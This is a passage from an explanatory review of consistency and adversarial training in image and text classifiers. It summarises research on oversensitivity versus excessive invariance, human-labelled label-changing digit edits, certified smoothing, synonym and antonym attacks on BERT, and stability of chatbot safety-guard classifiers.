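| Accuracy on test images | 62.82% | 68.63% | 70.56% | 70.52% | 68.65% |

The rise and fall match the theory, although too large a weight could also hurt for other reasons, such as partial collapse. A second test kept the weight at 10 and varied the number of random transformations, such as crops or flips, applied to each image. With one or two, training with the penalty reached about 70.7% and did better than training on labelled copies. With ten, it fell to 68.95%, below the 69.66% for labelled copies. Yang and colleagues think that with ten transformations the penalty was enforcing agreement between images whose labels had changed.

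A finite penalty weight makes a model partly invariant. Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, show that in networks without nonlinear steps, the best solution moves continuously towards a fully invariant model as the penalty grows. In the two-input example, the gap likewise shrinks smoothly but never quite reaches zero. Partial invariance is useful when an invariance holds only roughly. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) describes a penalty on the part of a network that breaks a symmetry, such as rotation. In a toy classification problem, the trained model departed from the symmetry only where the data required it. This result is only indirect evidence about consistency training, because the penalty acts on the network's internal components and does not compare copies of an input.

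### When distance and meaning disagree

Much research on robustness limits alterations by size. It assumes that a small enough change never alters the correct answer and trains the model to be stable within a chosen radius. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show why no radius may be right. Their definitions restate oversensitivity and excessive invariance for altered versions within the radius of an input that the model classifies correctly:

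- **Sensitivity adversarial example:** the model changes its answer. The definition takes for granted that the correct answer has stayed the same.
- **Invariance adversarial example:** the model keeps its answer, but the labelling oracle now gives the input a different label. Inputs that people could not label at all do not count.

They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. If this fails for even one input, the distance is misaligned.

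For text, a common distance is the number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Measured from "Patient reports no chest pain", it gives:

| Altered note | Distance | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Pateint reports no chest pain" | 2 | Routine |
| "Patient reports chest pain" | 3 | Urgent |
| "Pateint reprots no chest pain" | 4 | Routine |

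A model that is stable within a radius of 3 or more gives the wrong answer to the second note, which lacks the "no". A model that is stable only within a smaller radius may wrongly change its answer on the third note, which has two typos. So no radius includes the third note and excludes the second. In other notes, even a radius of 2 can be too large, since "hypotension" (low blood pressure) and "hypertension" (high blood pressure) are only two characters apart.

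The same argument applies in general. When the distance is misaligned for an input, the nearest input with a different label is closer than some input with the same label. If the radius is too small to include the differently labelled input, it also excludes the one with the same label, and the model may be oversensitive there. If the radius is large enough to include the differently labelled input, a stable model is excessively invariant. This holds for any model that is stable throughout the radius, however it was trained. A divergence penalty with a finite weight does not guarantee that stability, so the model may avoid excessive invariance on some inputs, but with weaker protection against oversensitivity.

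One response is to use a different radius for each input. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) points out that a large fixed radius causes conflicts near the boundary between two classes, while a small one leaves inputs far from the boundary with less protection than they could safely have. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes a radius of at most half the distance to the nearest training example with a different label, so that the regions around two examples overlap only if their labels agree.

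This rule removes the conflicts between examples, but not the problem in the table, where all three distances are measured from the same note. The radius also depends on which notes the dataset contains. If the closest urgent note in the training data differs from this one by 40 characters, the rule allows a radius of 20, which is more than large enough to allow deleting "no".

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfectly aligned distance, which would solve the problem, is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If a developer had such a distance for the clinic's notes, one labelled urgent note and one labelled routine note would be enough to classify every other note correctly, because alignment guarantees that a note is always closer to the example that shares its label. A perfect classifier also gives an aligned distance, which is 0 if two inputs belong to the same class and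 1 if they don't.

This means that finding the right measure of similarity first is not a shortcut to a reliable model. But a developer who wants stability under some harmless changes, such as a fixed list of common misspellings, needs only a rule that is right about those changes.

### Why accuracy may not reveal the error

Tramèr and colleagues found image classifiers that had high test accuracy even though they kept the same answer when an image was altered and people said the digit had changed. They attribute this to "overly robust features", which predict the label well in a particular dataset and withstand large alterations but have little to do with the label in general.

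Their model has two classes, −1 and +1. The first feature, x₁, is −0.5 or +0.5, and its sign is the correct label by definition. The second feature, x₂, is −1 or +1 and in the world at large agrees with the label barely more often than chance. Many further features each carry a little information and a lot of noise. Datasets, however, are tidier than the world, because people select and clean the examples. In the dataset, x₂ agrees with the label about 95% of the time. (The exact figure depends on a setting in the model.)

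Suppose a developer trains for stability against changes of up to 0.99 in every feature. Such a change can flip the sign of x₁ but not of x₂, so a classifier that relies on x₁ is unstable. A classifier that uses only x₂ has about 95% accuracy on the dataset and keeps it under every allowed change. But a change of more than 0.5 in x₁ can change the true label while this classifier's prediction stays the same. An attacker who can choose the change can therefore make it wrong on every input.

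The ordinary classifier, by contrast, gets nearly every label right because it gives most weight to x₁, but it also uses the many weak features, so tiny changes to all of them at once can flip its answer.

Tramèr and colleagues state this for a model that has to withstand the worst change, but a consistency penalty on random copies creates the same incentive. If the copies shift each feature by a random amount between −0.99 and 0.99, the sign of x₁ flips in about a quarter of them. A classifier that uses x₁ correctly changes its answer on those copies and is penalized each time, while one that uses x₂ incurs no penalty. If the loss were the number of errors plus λ times the number of disagreements, the classifier that uses x₂ would have the lower loss once λ exceeded about 0.18.

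In the clinic's data, an overly robust feature might be a header. Suppose almost every urgent note came from the emergency desk, with the desk's name at the top. A model that relies on the header and ignores "no" would score well on the clinic's test notes and would be very stable under rewording. It would fail on a note from the emergency desk about a patient with no chest pain, but the test set would contain few such notes.

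The effect reverses if the copies randomise x₂ and leave x₁ alone. The classifier that reads x₂ then changes its answer on half of the copies, while the classifier that reads x₁ never does, so the penalty favours the feature that defines the label. For the clinic, this would mean pairing each note with a copy that has a random header. Tramèr and colleagues suggest this kind of data augmentation as a partial remedy. In their digit experiments, it reduced excessive invariance, but not to the level of an ordinary model.

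Copies that an algorithm designs to mislead the model carry a further risk, because their effect changes during training. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) analyses a similar model with one strong feature and many weak ones. The most misleading change to an ordinary classifier's input alters the weak features, which does not change the correct label. Once the classifier is robust, the most misleading change alters the strong feature, and the correct label tends to change too. Training on such copies with a large radius may therefore first remove oversensitivity and then create excessive invariance.

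### Alterations chosen by meaning

The argument about distance also applies to language models, although their developers rarely work with a radius and instead use paraphrases, added remarks and typos. Tramèr and colleagues' definition covers any measure of distance, including a score for how similar two sentences are in meaning. If a developer accepts every pair above some score, choosing the threshold raises the same difficulty as choosing the radius. A score that rates "chest pain" as closer to "no chest pain" than to a loose paraphrase is misaligned, and no threshold will fix it.

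A perturbation is benign, however, if it leaves the correct answer unchanged, regardless of distance. Jacobsen and colleagues use the same test. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) use a stricter one, which requires the whole distribution of labels to stay the same, and mention swapping words for synonyms as an example. Under such a definition, the penalty acts only on harmless pairs, so the argument from misalignment no longer applies.

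To use this definition, someone still has to decide whether two texts have the same correct answer, and the proof about distances applies to that decision too. A checker that always made this decision correctly could be combined with one labelled note from each class to make a perfect classifier. Developers who make paraphrases with translation software or another language model are relying on an imperfect checker.

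It doesn't have to be perfect, because it can reject any pair it is unsure about. What matters is the share of accepted pairs in which the answer has changed. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) gives a simple bound that holds for any way of generating alterations:

accuracy on altered inputs ≥ accuracy on original inputs − share of labels that change − share of predictions that change

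Suppose the clinic's model is right on 96% of the original notes and changes its answer on 1% of the copies, and suppose 2% of the copies have a different correct answer from their originals. Then the model is right on at least 93% of the copies.

The bound is an average that counts all invalid copies equally. If these copies are spread randomly across all kinds of content, the rest of the training data can probably outweigh them. They may instead share a cause. Translation software that drops a "no" from one note in fifty makes few mistakes overall, but each mistake trains the model to ignore the same word.

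## Experiments on image classifiers

A divergence penalty is easiest to test on images, because faint noise and blur almost never change the correct label. The penalty has made predictions more stable under these changes, usually with a small loss of accuracy and sometimes with none. It is less clear whether the same models also miss edits that do change the correct label, because the best evidence on that comes from models trained in other ways.

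### Gains from a divergence penalty

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, used the penalty to improve randomized smoothing, a way of obtaining certified robustness. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to an image many times (100,000 times in their tests), classifies every noisy copy and outputs the class that wins most often. If the winner takes a share p of the copies and the noise has standard deviation σ, the output provably stays the same for any change to the image shorter than

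radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The guaranteed radius grows as more of the noisy copies agree. With σ = 0.5, it is 0.64 for a winning share of 90% and 1.16 for a share of 99%.

Jeong and Shin therefore penalised disagreement among the copies. Their penalty is the cross-entropy between each copy's prediction and the average prediction, which equals a KL divergence plus the entropy of the average. The entropy part pushes the model to settle on one class. They trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes:

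| Noise σ | Penalty weight λ | Average certified radius | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.424 | 76.6% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.551 | 75.9% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.525 | 65.7% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.725 | 64.8% |
| 0.50 | 20 | 0.737 | 59.0% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.542 | 47.2% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 0.727 | 47.1% |
| 1.00 | 20 | 0.742 | 43.8% |

At σ = 0.5, a weight of 10 raised the average radius by 38% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Doubling the weight added only 0.012 to the radius and lowered accuracy by another 5.8 points. On larger photographs in 1,000 classes, a weight of 10 raised the radius from 0.733 to 0.809 and lowered accuracy from 57% to 54%.

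Too large a weight makes the certificate useless. On handwritten digits, a weight of 40 often produced a classifier with the largest possible radius for every input and accuracy no better than guessing. The classifier had again collapsed to a single answer, and a certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, not that it is right. When Jeong and Shin used KL alone, without the entropy part, the penalty still enlarged the certified radius, but by less, and at large weights it often drove the predictions close to equal probabilities for every class.

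Which predictions were compared also mattered. Stability training, which compares the clean image with a noisy copy, gave an average radius of 0.521 at σ = 0.5, slightly below the 0.525 from noise alone. Jeong and Shin think this is because stability training requires one network to do well on both clean and noisy images, while their method requires it to do well only on noisy ones.

Nandi and colleagues point out that a larger radius at lower accuracy is not always an improvement. With their KL penalty, roughly doubling the noise in training and testing raised the average radius only from 0.742 to 0.769, while accuracy fell from 59.30% to 44.49%. They recommend comparing the radii that different methods reach at the accuracy a user needs.

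The 2026 loss that Khazem proposed, with a KL penalty and a margin term, gives no certificate. It aims at accuracy, stability under everyday image damage, and calibration, which means that predictions made with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. A common measure is the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To separate the two added terms, Khazem trained one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with each term alone and with both:

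| Loss | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 75.53% | 19.29% |
| With the margin term | 75.89% | 16.45% |
| With the KL penalty | 76.21% | 14.32% |
| With both | 77.65% | 12.62% |

The KL penalty alone therefore gave a modest gain in both columns. Khazem mentions a slight drop in accuracy in this setting, but the reported figures show a gain of 2.1 points for the full loss. Across six datasets and seven network designs, the full loss had the highest accuracy in 27 of 38 combinations. On the smallest network, a method that blends pairs of training images usually did better, and Khazem suspects that a small network lacks the capacity to meet both added goals.

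Much of the calibration gain is possible without retraining. With another network on CIFAR-100, the full loss cut the calibration error from 24.57% to 3.13%. Temperature scaling, which divides a finished model's logits by a single number, cut the ordinary model's calibration error to 3.42%. The full loss also raised that network's accuracy from 63.41% to 69.23%, which temperature scaling could not have done because it doesn't change any predicted class.

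Khazem trained on noise and blur, so better accuracy on noisy and blurred images might only reflect familiarity with those changes. On CIFAR-10, the consistency loss raised accuracy by 2.7 points on noisy images and 2.3 on blurred ones. It also helped with kinds of damage absent from training, but the gains were about half as large or less, at 0.8 points for weather effects and 1.3 for digital ones such as compression.

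Khazem's experiments used small or specialised datasets, but far larger models have the same weakness. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Meta that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. Ordinary editing, such as compression or a change of brightness, altered those numbers enough to make that software less accurate. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning can make such models more stable without making them less useful.

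Jeong and Shin, Nandi and colleagues, and Khazem all measured accuracy on standard test images and stability under noise, damage or changes of limited size. None of them edited an image so that its correct label changed, and no published study appears to have tested a divergence penalty on images this way. Khazem's accuracy gains give some indirect reassurance because they were especially large on a set of 102 flower species with small visual differences between them, so the penalty cannot have erased most of those differences. But a model that relies on overly robust features can also score well on a standard test set.

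### Editing a digit until people see another one

Tramèr and colleagues ran the missing kind of test on adversarially trained and certified classifiers. They don't describe any of the models behind their results as trained with a divergence penalty. Adversarial training pushes harder towards invariance because it gives each misleading copy the original label, so the effects below may differ in size under consistency training.

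They chose MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, because it was the only image dataset on which models withstood sizeable changes. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and an edit of size 0.3 may change every pixel by up to 0.3. The automated edits worked as follows:

1. Take a test image, such as a 3.
2. Collect training images of other digits, and rotate, shift, skew or resize them within limits that should leave each digit recognisable.
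3. Find the transformed image closest to the original. For some digits the search covered only the most promising targets, so a 1 always moved towards a 7 or a 4.
4. Move each pixel of the original towards that image, by no more than the allowed size.

Another set of edits limited the number of changed pixels. The software grouped the pixels that differed strongly between the two images, tried every combination of groups and kept the one that an image-generating network rated most plausible as the new digit. The successful edits changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in a pixel editor. Nobody used the tested models' outputs to make any of these images, so the edits were not tailored to defeat a particular defence.

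Forty people then classified 100 images each, half of them unaltered. An edit counted as successful only if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a label different from the original. The raters were reliable, since all of them gave the same answer on 98 of 100 unaltered digits. They judged the edits as follows:

| Edit | Share that changed the human label |
|---|---|
| Few pixels, automated | 55% |
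| Size 0.3, automated | 21% |
| Size 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Size 0.4, automated | 37% |
| Size 0.4, by hand | 88% |

A model that keeps its answer on the successful edits is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues measured how often each model gave the same label as the raters on those images. An asterisk marks edits outside the range for which the defence was built, where a low score is no fair test of its design:

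| Model | Size 0.3 | Size 0.4 | Few pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% | 80% |
| Adversarially trained at size 0.3 | 0% | 16%* | 56%* |
| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% | 47% |

The 33% is seven images out of 21, and the adversarially trained model got none of them right. The Binary-ABS defence first turns every pixel fully black or white. This makes it stable under faint noise but also erases faint strokes. In an example from the earlier paper by Jacobsen, a 1 and an image that people read as a 4 become identical once every pixel is rounded to black or white, so the rest of the classifier cannot tell them apart.

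Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models against changes of increasing size. The larger the size, the less often the model agreed with the raters on label-changing edits. Even training against changes below 0.1 left a model worse on these edits than no defence. Protection dropped sharply just beyond the training size, and a model trained at size 0.3 kept 92% accuracy under attacks of that size but 7% under attacks of size 0.4. The excessive invariance extended further beyond the training size. A model trained at size 0.2 was worse than the undefended one on label-changing edits of size 0.3 and above.

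The certified model is the clearest example. Its designers had proved that at least 87% of its predictions on the test set were right and would stay the same under any change of up to 0.4. Across all 100 automated edits of that size, including those that had not changed the human label, the model gave the original label 96% of the time and the raters' label 63% of the time. The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 60%. On the hand-made edits, the model agreed with the raters 12% of the time.

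Those scores are about what a perfectly stable model would get. A model that never changes its answer is right on 63% of the edits if 37% of them change the label, and on 12% if 88% do. The proof of stability was correct, but it supported a claim about accuracy only if no change of size 0.4 alters what people see.

The sample is small and the task is simple, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about other classifiers. The underlying problem probably extends to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues show that replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry can alter an image no more, in measured distance, than adding random noise that people barely notice, so here too distance is a poor guide to whether the label has changed. They also cite work in which changes of size 32/255, or about 0.13, moved CIFAR-10 photographs from one class towards another, even though other researchers were training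 models to withstand changes of exactly that size. But they did not ask people to label edited photographs or test models on them.

### Ordinary networks are already too invariant

The undefended model misclassified two thirds of the successful size-0.3 edits, so robust training increased an error that was already there. Jacobsen and colleagues had earlier found how severe this error can be in networks with no special training for invariance.

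Researchers built a classifier that can run backwards. Its final layer holds as many numbers as the image has, but the classifier uses only some of them as logits, one for each class, and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the logits from one image with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second, yet the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first across all 1,000 classes. The classifier's error rate on ordinary photographs was 29.5%, similar to that of common networks of the time, so the effect did not come from a poor classifier. The researchers also produced the same failure in a conventional network, which cannot run backwards, by searching for such images step by step.

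Jacobsen and colleagues blame the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but gives no further reward for using other features once a few suffice. They proposed an extra loss in which a second classifier tries to predict the label from the numbers the main network ignores when classifying, and the main network learns to keep label information out of those numbers. Their image edits can replace the whole picture, so they show what the network ignores but not how often it would err on realistic inputs.

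An artificial task from Jacobsen shows why a single kind of test can miss such a blind spot. Points lie on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the model must identify which sphere a point is on. The model measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the 500 coordinates, yet it is almost always right on randomly chosen points.

If a point moves along the outer sphere until much of its length lies in the ten coordinates the model ignores, the model misclassifies it as inner, which is oversensitivity. If a point on the inner sphere gains length in those coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, the model still classifies it as inner, which is excessive invariance. Both errors come from ignoring the same coordinates. But label-preserving changes cause errors only on outer points, and label-changing ones only on inner points, so a developer who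 tested only one kind of change would find no errors on half of the inputs.

### Training on both kinds of change

Data augmentation partly reduced the excessive invariance of Tramèr and colleagues' digit models. During training, the researchers rotated and shifted each digit slightly in ten random ways, attacked every version with pixel changes, and trained the model on the version that misled it most.

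A plausible cause of the improvement is that MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the training data contain few images that lie between two classes. A model can then keep its answer constant over a wide region around each training digit without contradicting a label. Rotated and shifted copies fill part of the gap between classes, and training for stability to large input changes became harder when they were added, as expected if the regions around different digits overlap.

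However, rotation and shifting randomise only some of the irrelevant features. Tramèr and colleagues mention the number of bright pixels, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well in this dataset and survives changes of size 0.4, although it should be a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8 in general. Rotating or shifting a digit barely changes that number, so a model trained on rotated and shifted digits can still use it. This is probably one reason the remedy only partly worked.

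Another approach is to put label-changing edits into the training data. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, generated such edits with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and found that the labels it assigned were often wrong. They asked ten people to label 500 of the images and used the most common answer as the label. Retraining an ordinary network on 500 edits with the algorithm's labels reduced its accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9% to 7.9%. With human labels, accuracy fell only to 95.0%.

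This objection concerns the use of the edits as training data. It does not undo the agreement figures from the human study, because Tramèr and colleagues took the labels for those from their raters. Rauter and colleagues also reproduced the tradeoff with their own network, testing it on 100 hand-made edits from the earlier study:

| Training | Unaltered digits | Misleading harmless changes | Label-changing edits |
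|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then label-changing edits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on harmless changes and label-changing changes one after the other partly undid the protection gained first. Training on both at once gave fairly high accuracy on both, although adversarial training alone did better on harmless changes and ordinary training did better on label-changing ones.

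Which model is best depends on the inputs it will receive. Rauter and colleagues calculate that the model trained on both harmless and label-changing alterations has the highest combined accuracy when label-changing edits make up between 43% and 90% of the altered inputs. If nearly all alterations are harmless, adversarial training alone does better, so the reason to choose mixed training would be to avoid rare but serious errors. The experiment used one small network, one dataset and only 500 training edits, and the results fluctuated during training. At one point the model reached 87% on harmless changes and 76% on label-changing edits, but choosing the best point afterwards would overstate the method's performance.

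Labelled edits should restrain a divergence penalty too, as in the clinic example, but no image study appears to have tried it.

### Stable predictions can be wrong

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested whether stability is a sign of correctness in finished models, without training them for consistency. They altered each image in six mild ways, including a two-degree rotation, faint noise and compression. They then computed a consistency score from how often the predicted class stayed the same and how much the confidence changed.

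They then tested how well the score separated right predictions from wrong ones, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. For 16 combinations of network and dataset, the consistency score reached 81.9% using seven passes through the network, while the model's own confidence in its answer reached 87.6% using one. Among predictions made with at least 90% confidence, the share of edits that left the class unchanged separated right from wrong no better than guessing, at 50.8%.

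An inequality explains most of this. If γ is the gap between the two highest logits and Δ is the change that an edit makes to the logits, the predicted class can change only when

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ. If the gap is 3 and the logits move by a length of 2, the right side is about 2.83 and the answer cannot change. The gap is already visible in the output for the unaltered image. The edits could add information only if they moved the logits further for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same gap, and on clean images they hardly did.

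Stability was more informative than confidence when the confidence itself had been corrupted. On images that an algorithm had altered slightly to mislead the model, the consistency score distinguished attacked from clean images 83% of the time, compared with 37% for confidence, because compression and blur partly undo such an attack. An attacker who also optimised for stability could reduce the score's detection rate to 9%, but then fooled the model in only 6% of attempts, compared with 98% before.

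The clearest cases of stable error came from retinal scans, which a model had to classify as normal or as one of three diseases. One network was right on 62.9% of the scans but kept its answer under 91% of the edits, or about 90% excluding rotation, which left these small images unchanged. It recognised only 12% of the scans that showed drusen (deposits under the retina), and its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as its other answers. The edits were mild, but nobody checked that they preserved the diagnosis.

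Part of the cause was that 8% of the training scans showed drusen, compared with a quarter of the test scans. Adjusting the models' outputs for this difference in class frequencies raised the share of drusen they recognised from 14% to 53% on average. Kalita and Singh then produced the same failure deliberately by training a model on CIFAR-10 with only 2% of the usual bird and cat images. The model recognised 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but its answers for them stayed the same after 82% of the edits.

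Even without consistency training, these models made the same errors on the original and changed images. A divergence penalty is close to zero when the two predictions agree, so it would do almost nothing to correct such errors. Training on the missing bird and cat images would correct them.

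## Experiments on text classifiers

Both errors are easier to test for in text, because software can replace a word with its opposite, whereas Tramèr and colleagues needed forty people to decide whether an edited digit had become a different one. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) ran an early controlled test of this kind in *Balanced Adversarial Training* to see whether a classifier trained to ignore synonyms would also start to ignore antonyms.

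The experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from before the chatbot era, fine-tuned on two tasks. In sentence inference, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the duplicate-question task, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

To make the models robust, Chen and colleagues used a method introduced in *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020). Each training step randomly replaces words in a sentence with near-synonyms from lists, then trains the model on the altered sentence with the original label. The method uses the ordinary loss, with no penalty for divergence between two predictions. Like adversarial training, it probably pushes harder towards invariance than a divergence penalty would.

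Very long synonym lists can reduce accuracy. When Ye and colleagues raised the limit on list length from 20 words to 100, a small classifier's accuracy on film reviews hardly changed (88.5% against 88.1%), but with a limit of 1,000 it fell to 67.5%. Their lists could include synonyms of synonyms, so a long list may contain words far from the original meaning.

### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen and colleagues then attacked the trained models with two kinds of edit. The synonym attack replaced as many words as it needed to change the model's answer, starting with those that affected the prediction most. The antonym attack replaced a single word with its opposite and succeeded if the model kept its answer. They ran the antonym attack only on pairs whose label an antonym was likely to change, such as duplicate questions.

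In one example, BERT correctly classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates. Changing "digital" to "digitized" in one of them changed the prediction. Changing "difference" to "sameness" left the prediction at "duplicate" and raised BERT's confidence from 92.2% to 97.6%.

The table gives the attack success rates, the share of attacked inputs on which the model erred:

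| Model and task | Training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, inference | Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, inference | SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa, inference | Ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, inference | SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| BERT, duplicates | Ordinary | 90.8% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| BERT, duplicates | SAFER | 90.9% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
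| RoBERTa, duplicates | Ordinary | 91.2% | 18.9% | 40.5% |
| RoBERTa, duplicates | SAFER | 91.3% | 4.9% | 46.1% |

SAFER reduced oversensitivity and increased excessive invariance in all four cases. In three of them, accuracy on unaltered text changed by at most 0.2 points, so a standard test would not have shown the increase in excessive invariance.

However, the gain was much larger than the loss. On a mix of these two attacks, the SAFER version of BERT would make fewer errors than the ordinary one unless more than about 82% of the edits changed the meaning. A clinic might still prefer the ordinary model if missed reversals did far more harm than other errors.

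The tradeoff also depended on the batch size, the number of examples the model sees in each training step. With smaller batches, synonym attacks succeeded less often and antonym attacks more often. Chen and colleagues suspect that small batches make the model overfit to the altered sentences. A developer who chose the batch size by synonym robustness alone would pick the setting with the most antonym errors.

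An extra experiment is closer to the clinic example with the missing "no". The researchers added a negation to a verb or removed one, for example changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it". On duplicate questions, SAFER again made the models worse at noticing the change. On sentence inference there was no significant tradeoff, so a model that becomes less sensitive to antonyms does not necessarily become less sensitive to negation.

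Some of the automatic edits were not valid. A synonym can change the meaning, as when "race" in "the whole race of human kind" becomes "competition". An antonym can leave the label unchanged. For example, "we should have some outdoor activities" follows from a sentence saying that the weather is great and we should go out and have fun, and it still follows if "great" becomes "bad". A model that keeps its answer in this case is right, but the test counts the answer as an error. Chen and colleagues say that most antonym swaps did change the meaning, but they report no human labels for the edited sentences. Part of the rise in antonym errors may therefore come from cases where the model was right to keep its answer.

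### Is the tradeoff automatic?

Edits written by people avoid much of this problem. *CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) tested how adversarial training affects accuracy on such edits. The training method, FreeLB, adds small misleading changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the model, rather than swapping words. It raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 88.7% to 91.9% under synonym attacks, but lowered it from 89.8% to 87.7% on reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the verdict. On sentence inference, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.1% under synonym attacks and fell from 73.0% to 71.4% on the rewritten examples.

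RoBERTa lost only 0.4 and 0.6 points on the rewritten texts. These drops could be chance, but all four changes went in the same direction. In one review, the writer remembers the Muppets fondly but dislikes the film. Ordinary BERT correctly classified it as negative, but the FreeLB version classified it as positive, perhaps because it had learned to treat a few critical phrases as noise.

Chen and colleagues also found a counterexample when they tested A2T, a method introduced in Yoo and Qi's *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021). A2T searches for synonym swaps that mislead the model, discards those that seem to change the sentence's meaning, and adds the rest to the original training data, usually for about a fifth of the examples. For BERT on sentence inference, it cut synonym errors from 36.6% to 21.7%, while antonym errors stayed about level, at 56.5% against 57.5%.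 On duplicate questions, synonym errors fell from 21.2% to 14.7% and antonym errors from 44.9% to 36.3%. RoBERTa's antonym errors rose by one or two points.

So making a model robust to synonyms does not automatically make it miss antonyms. A2T may do less harm because it keeps the original sentences, alters fewer of them and checks the swaps more strictly, but no experiment tested these explanations separately. Yoo and Qi compared the synonym version of A2T with a variant in which a language model proposed replacements that fit the context. Such replacements can change the meaning, since "good" and "bad" both fit in "a … film". This variant tended to lower accuracy on unaltered text, while the synonym version sometimes raised it.

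### A penalty on paraphrases alone

Unlike these methods, *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) uses a consistency penalty. The paper is about guard models, classifiers that check whether a chatbot's reply is safe. One such model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, although both are refusals.

For each reply, a language model wrote paraphrases and then rejected those that it judged to have a different meaning. Training minimised the average absolute difference between the paraphrases' scores and one shared target:

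L = (1/n) · Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|

Here pᵢ is the score of paraphrase i and p̂ is the target. This measures a plain distance between probabilities instead of a KL or JS divergence, and it uses no correct labels.

Using the mean score as the target gave the most stable answers, but largely because the models moved towards calling everything safe. Some models no longer scored any reply in the range the researchers called confidently unsafe. Accuracy on a separate set of replies with human labels fell by about 0.7% of its earlier level in the larger models and 1.3% in the smaller ones. This is a mild form of collapse, but it would look like a success if only stability were measured.

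Pinneri and Louizos then chose the target according to the spread of the scores. Suppose four paraphrases of an unsafe reply score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.95. Training toward the mean, 0.35, would pull the three low scores up. Because the outlier is high, their rule sets the target at the 25th percentile, about 0.14, so training mainly pulls the outlier down. If the outlier is low, the rule uses the 75th percentile.

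With this target, accuracy rose on average, and paraphrases changed the verdict less often in all six models. But when replies were rewritten in styles absent from training, such as legalese or pirate talk, two of the larger models changed their verdict on confidently safe replies more often than before. The rate rose from 6.5% to 10.0% in one model and from 18.9% to 26.9% in the other.

The accuracy test could reveal a general drift towards "safe", but it was not designed to detect a model that overlooks one decisive word. Other recent work measures only stability. In *CDAE*, Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to keep BERT's representation of a sentence stable when 70% of its nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were replaced with synonyms, blanked out or deleted. When 90% of those words were deleted, the new representation still had a cosine similarity of 0.73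 to the original, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The study treats higher similarity as better, although a sentence that has lost so many words can hardly mean the same thing. Heydari and colleagues acknowledge that strong edits may change the meaning.

### Contrastive terms

A contrastive term pulls together inputs with the same meaning and pushes apart inputs with different meanings, whereas a consistency penalty only pulls. Chen and colleagues added such a term to the ordinary loss and called the method balanced adversarial training. (A later method, CoIN, uses a contrastive term to train large language models.)

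The term acts on the model's representation of the text, the list of numbers it computes before classifying. Let x be the original, xₛ a copy with synonyms, xₐ a copy with an antonym, and d the distance between two representations, which runs from 0 to 1. The pairwise version of the loss is

L = CE(x, y) + α · d(x, xₛ) + β · max(0, m − d(x, xₐ))

and the triplet version is

L = CE(x, y) + λ · max(0, d(x, xₛ) + m − d(x, xₐ))

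The weights α, β and λ set the strength of each part, and m is a margin. The pairwise loss treats the two distances separately. The triplet loss requires only that the antonym copy be at least m farther from the original than the synonym copy is.

Take the question about analog and digital systems, and suppose the copy with "digitized" is at distance 0.3 and the copy with "sameness" at 0.1, so the model places the reversed question closer. With m = 1, the triplet term is

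max(0, 0.3 + 1 − 0.1) = 1.2

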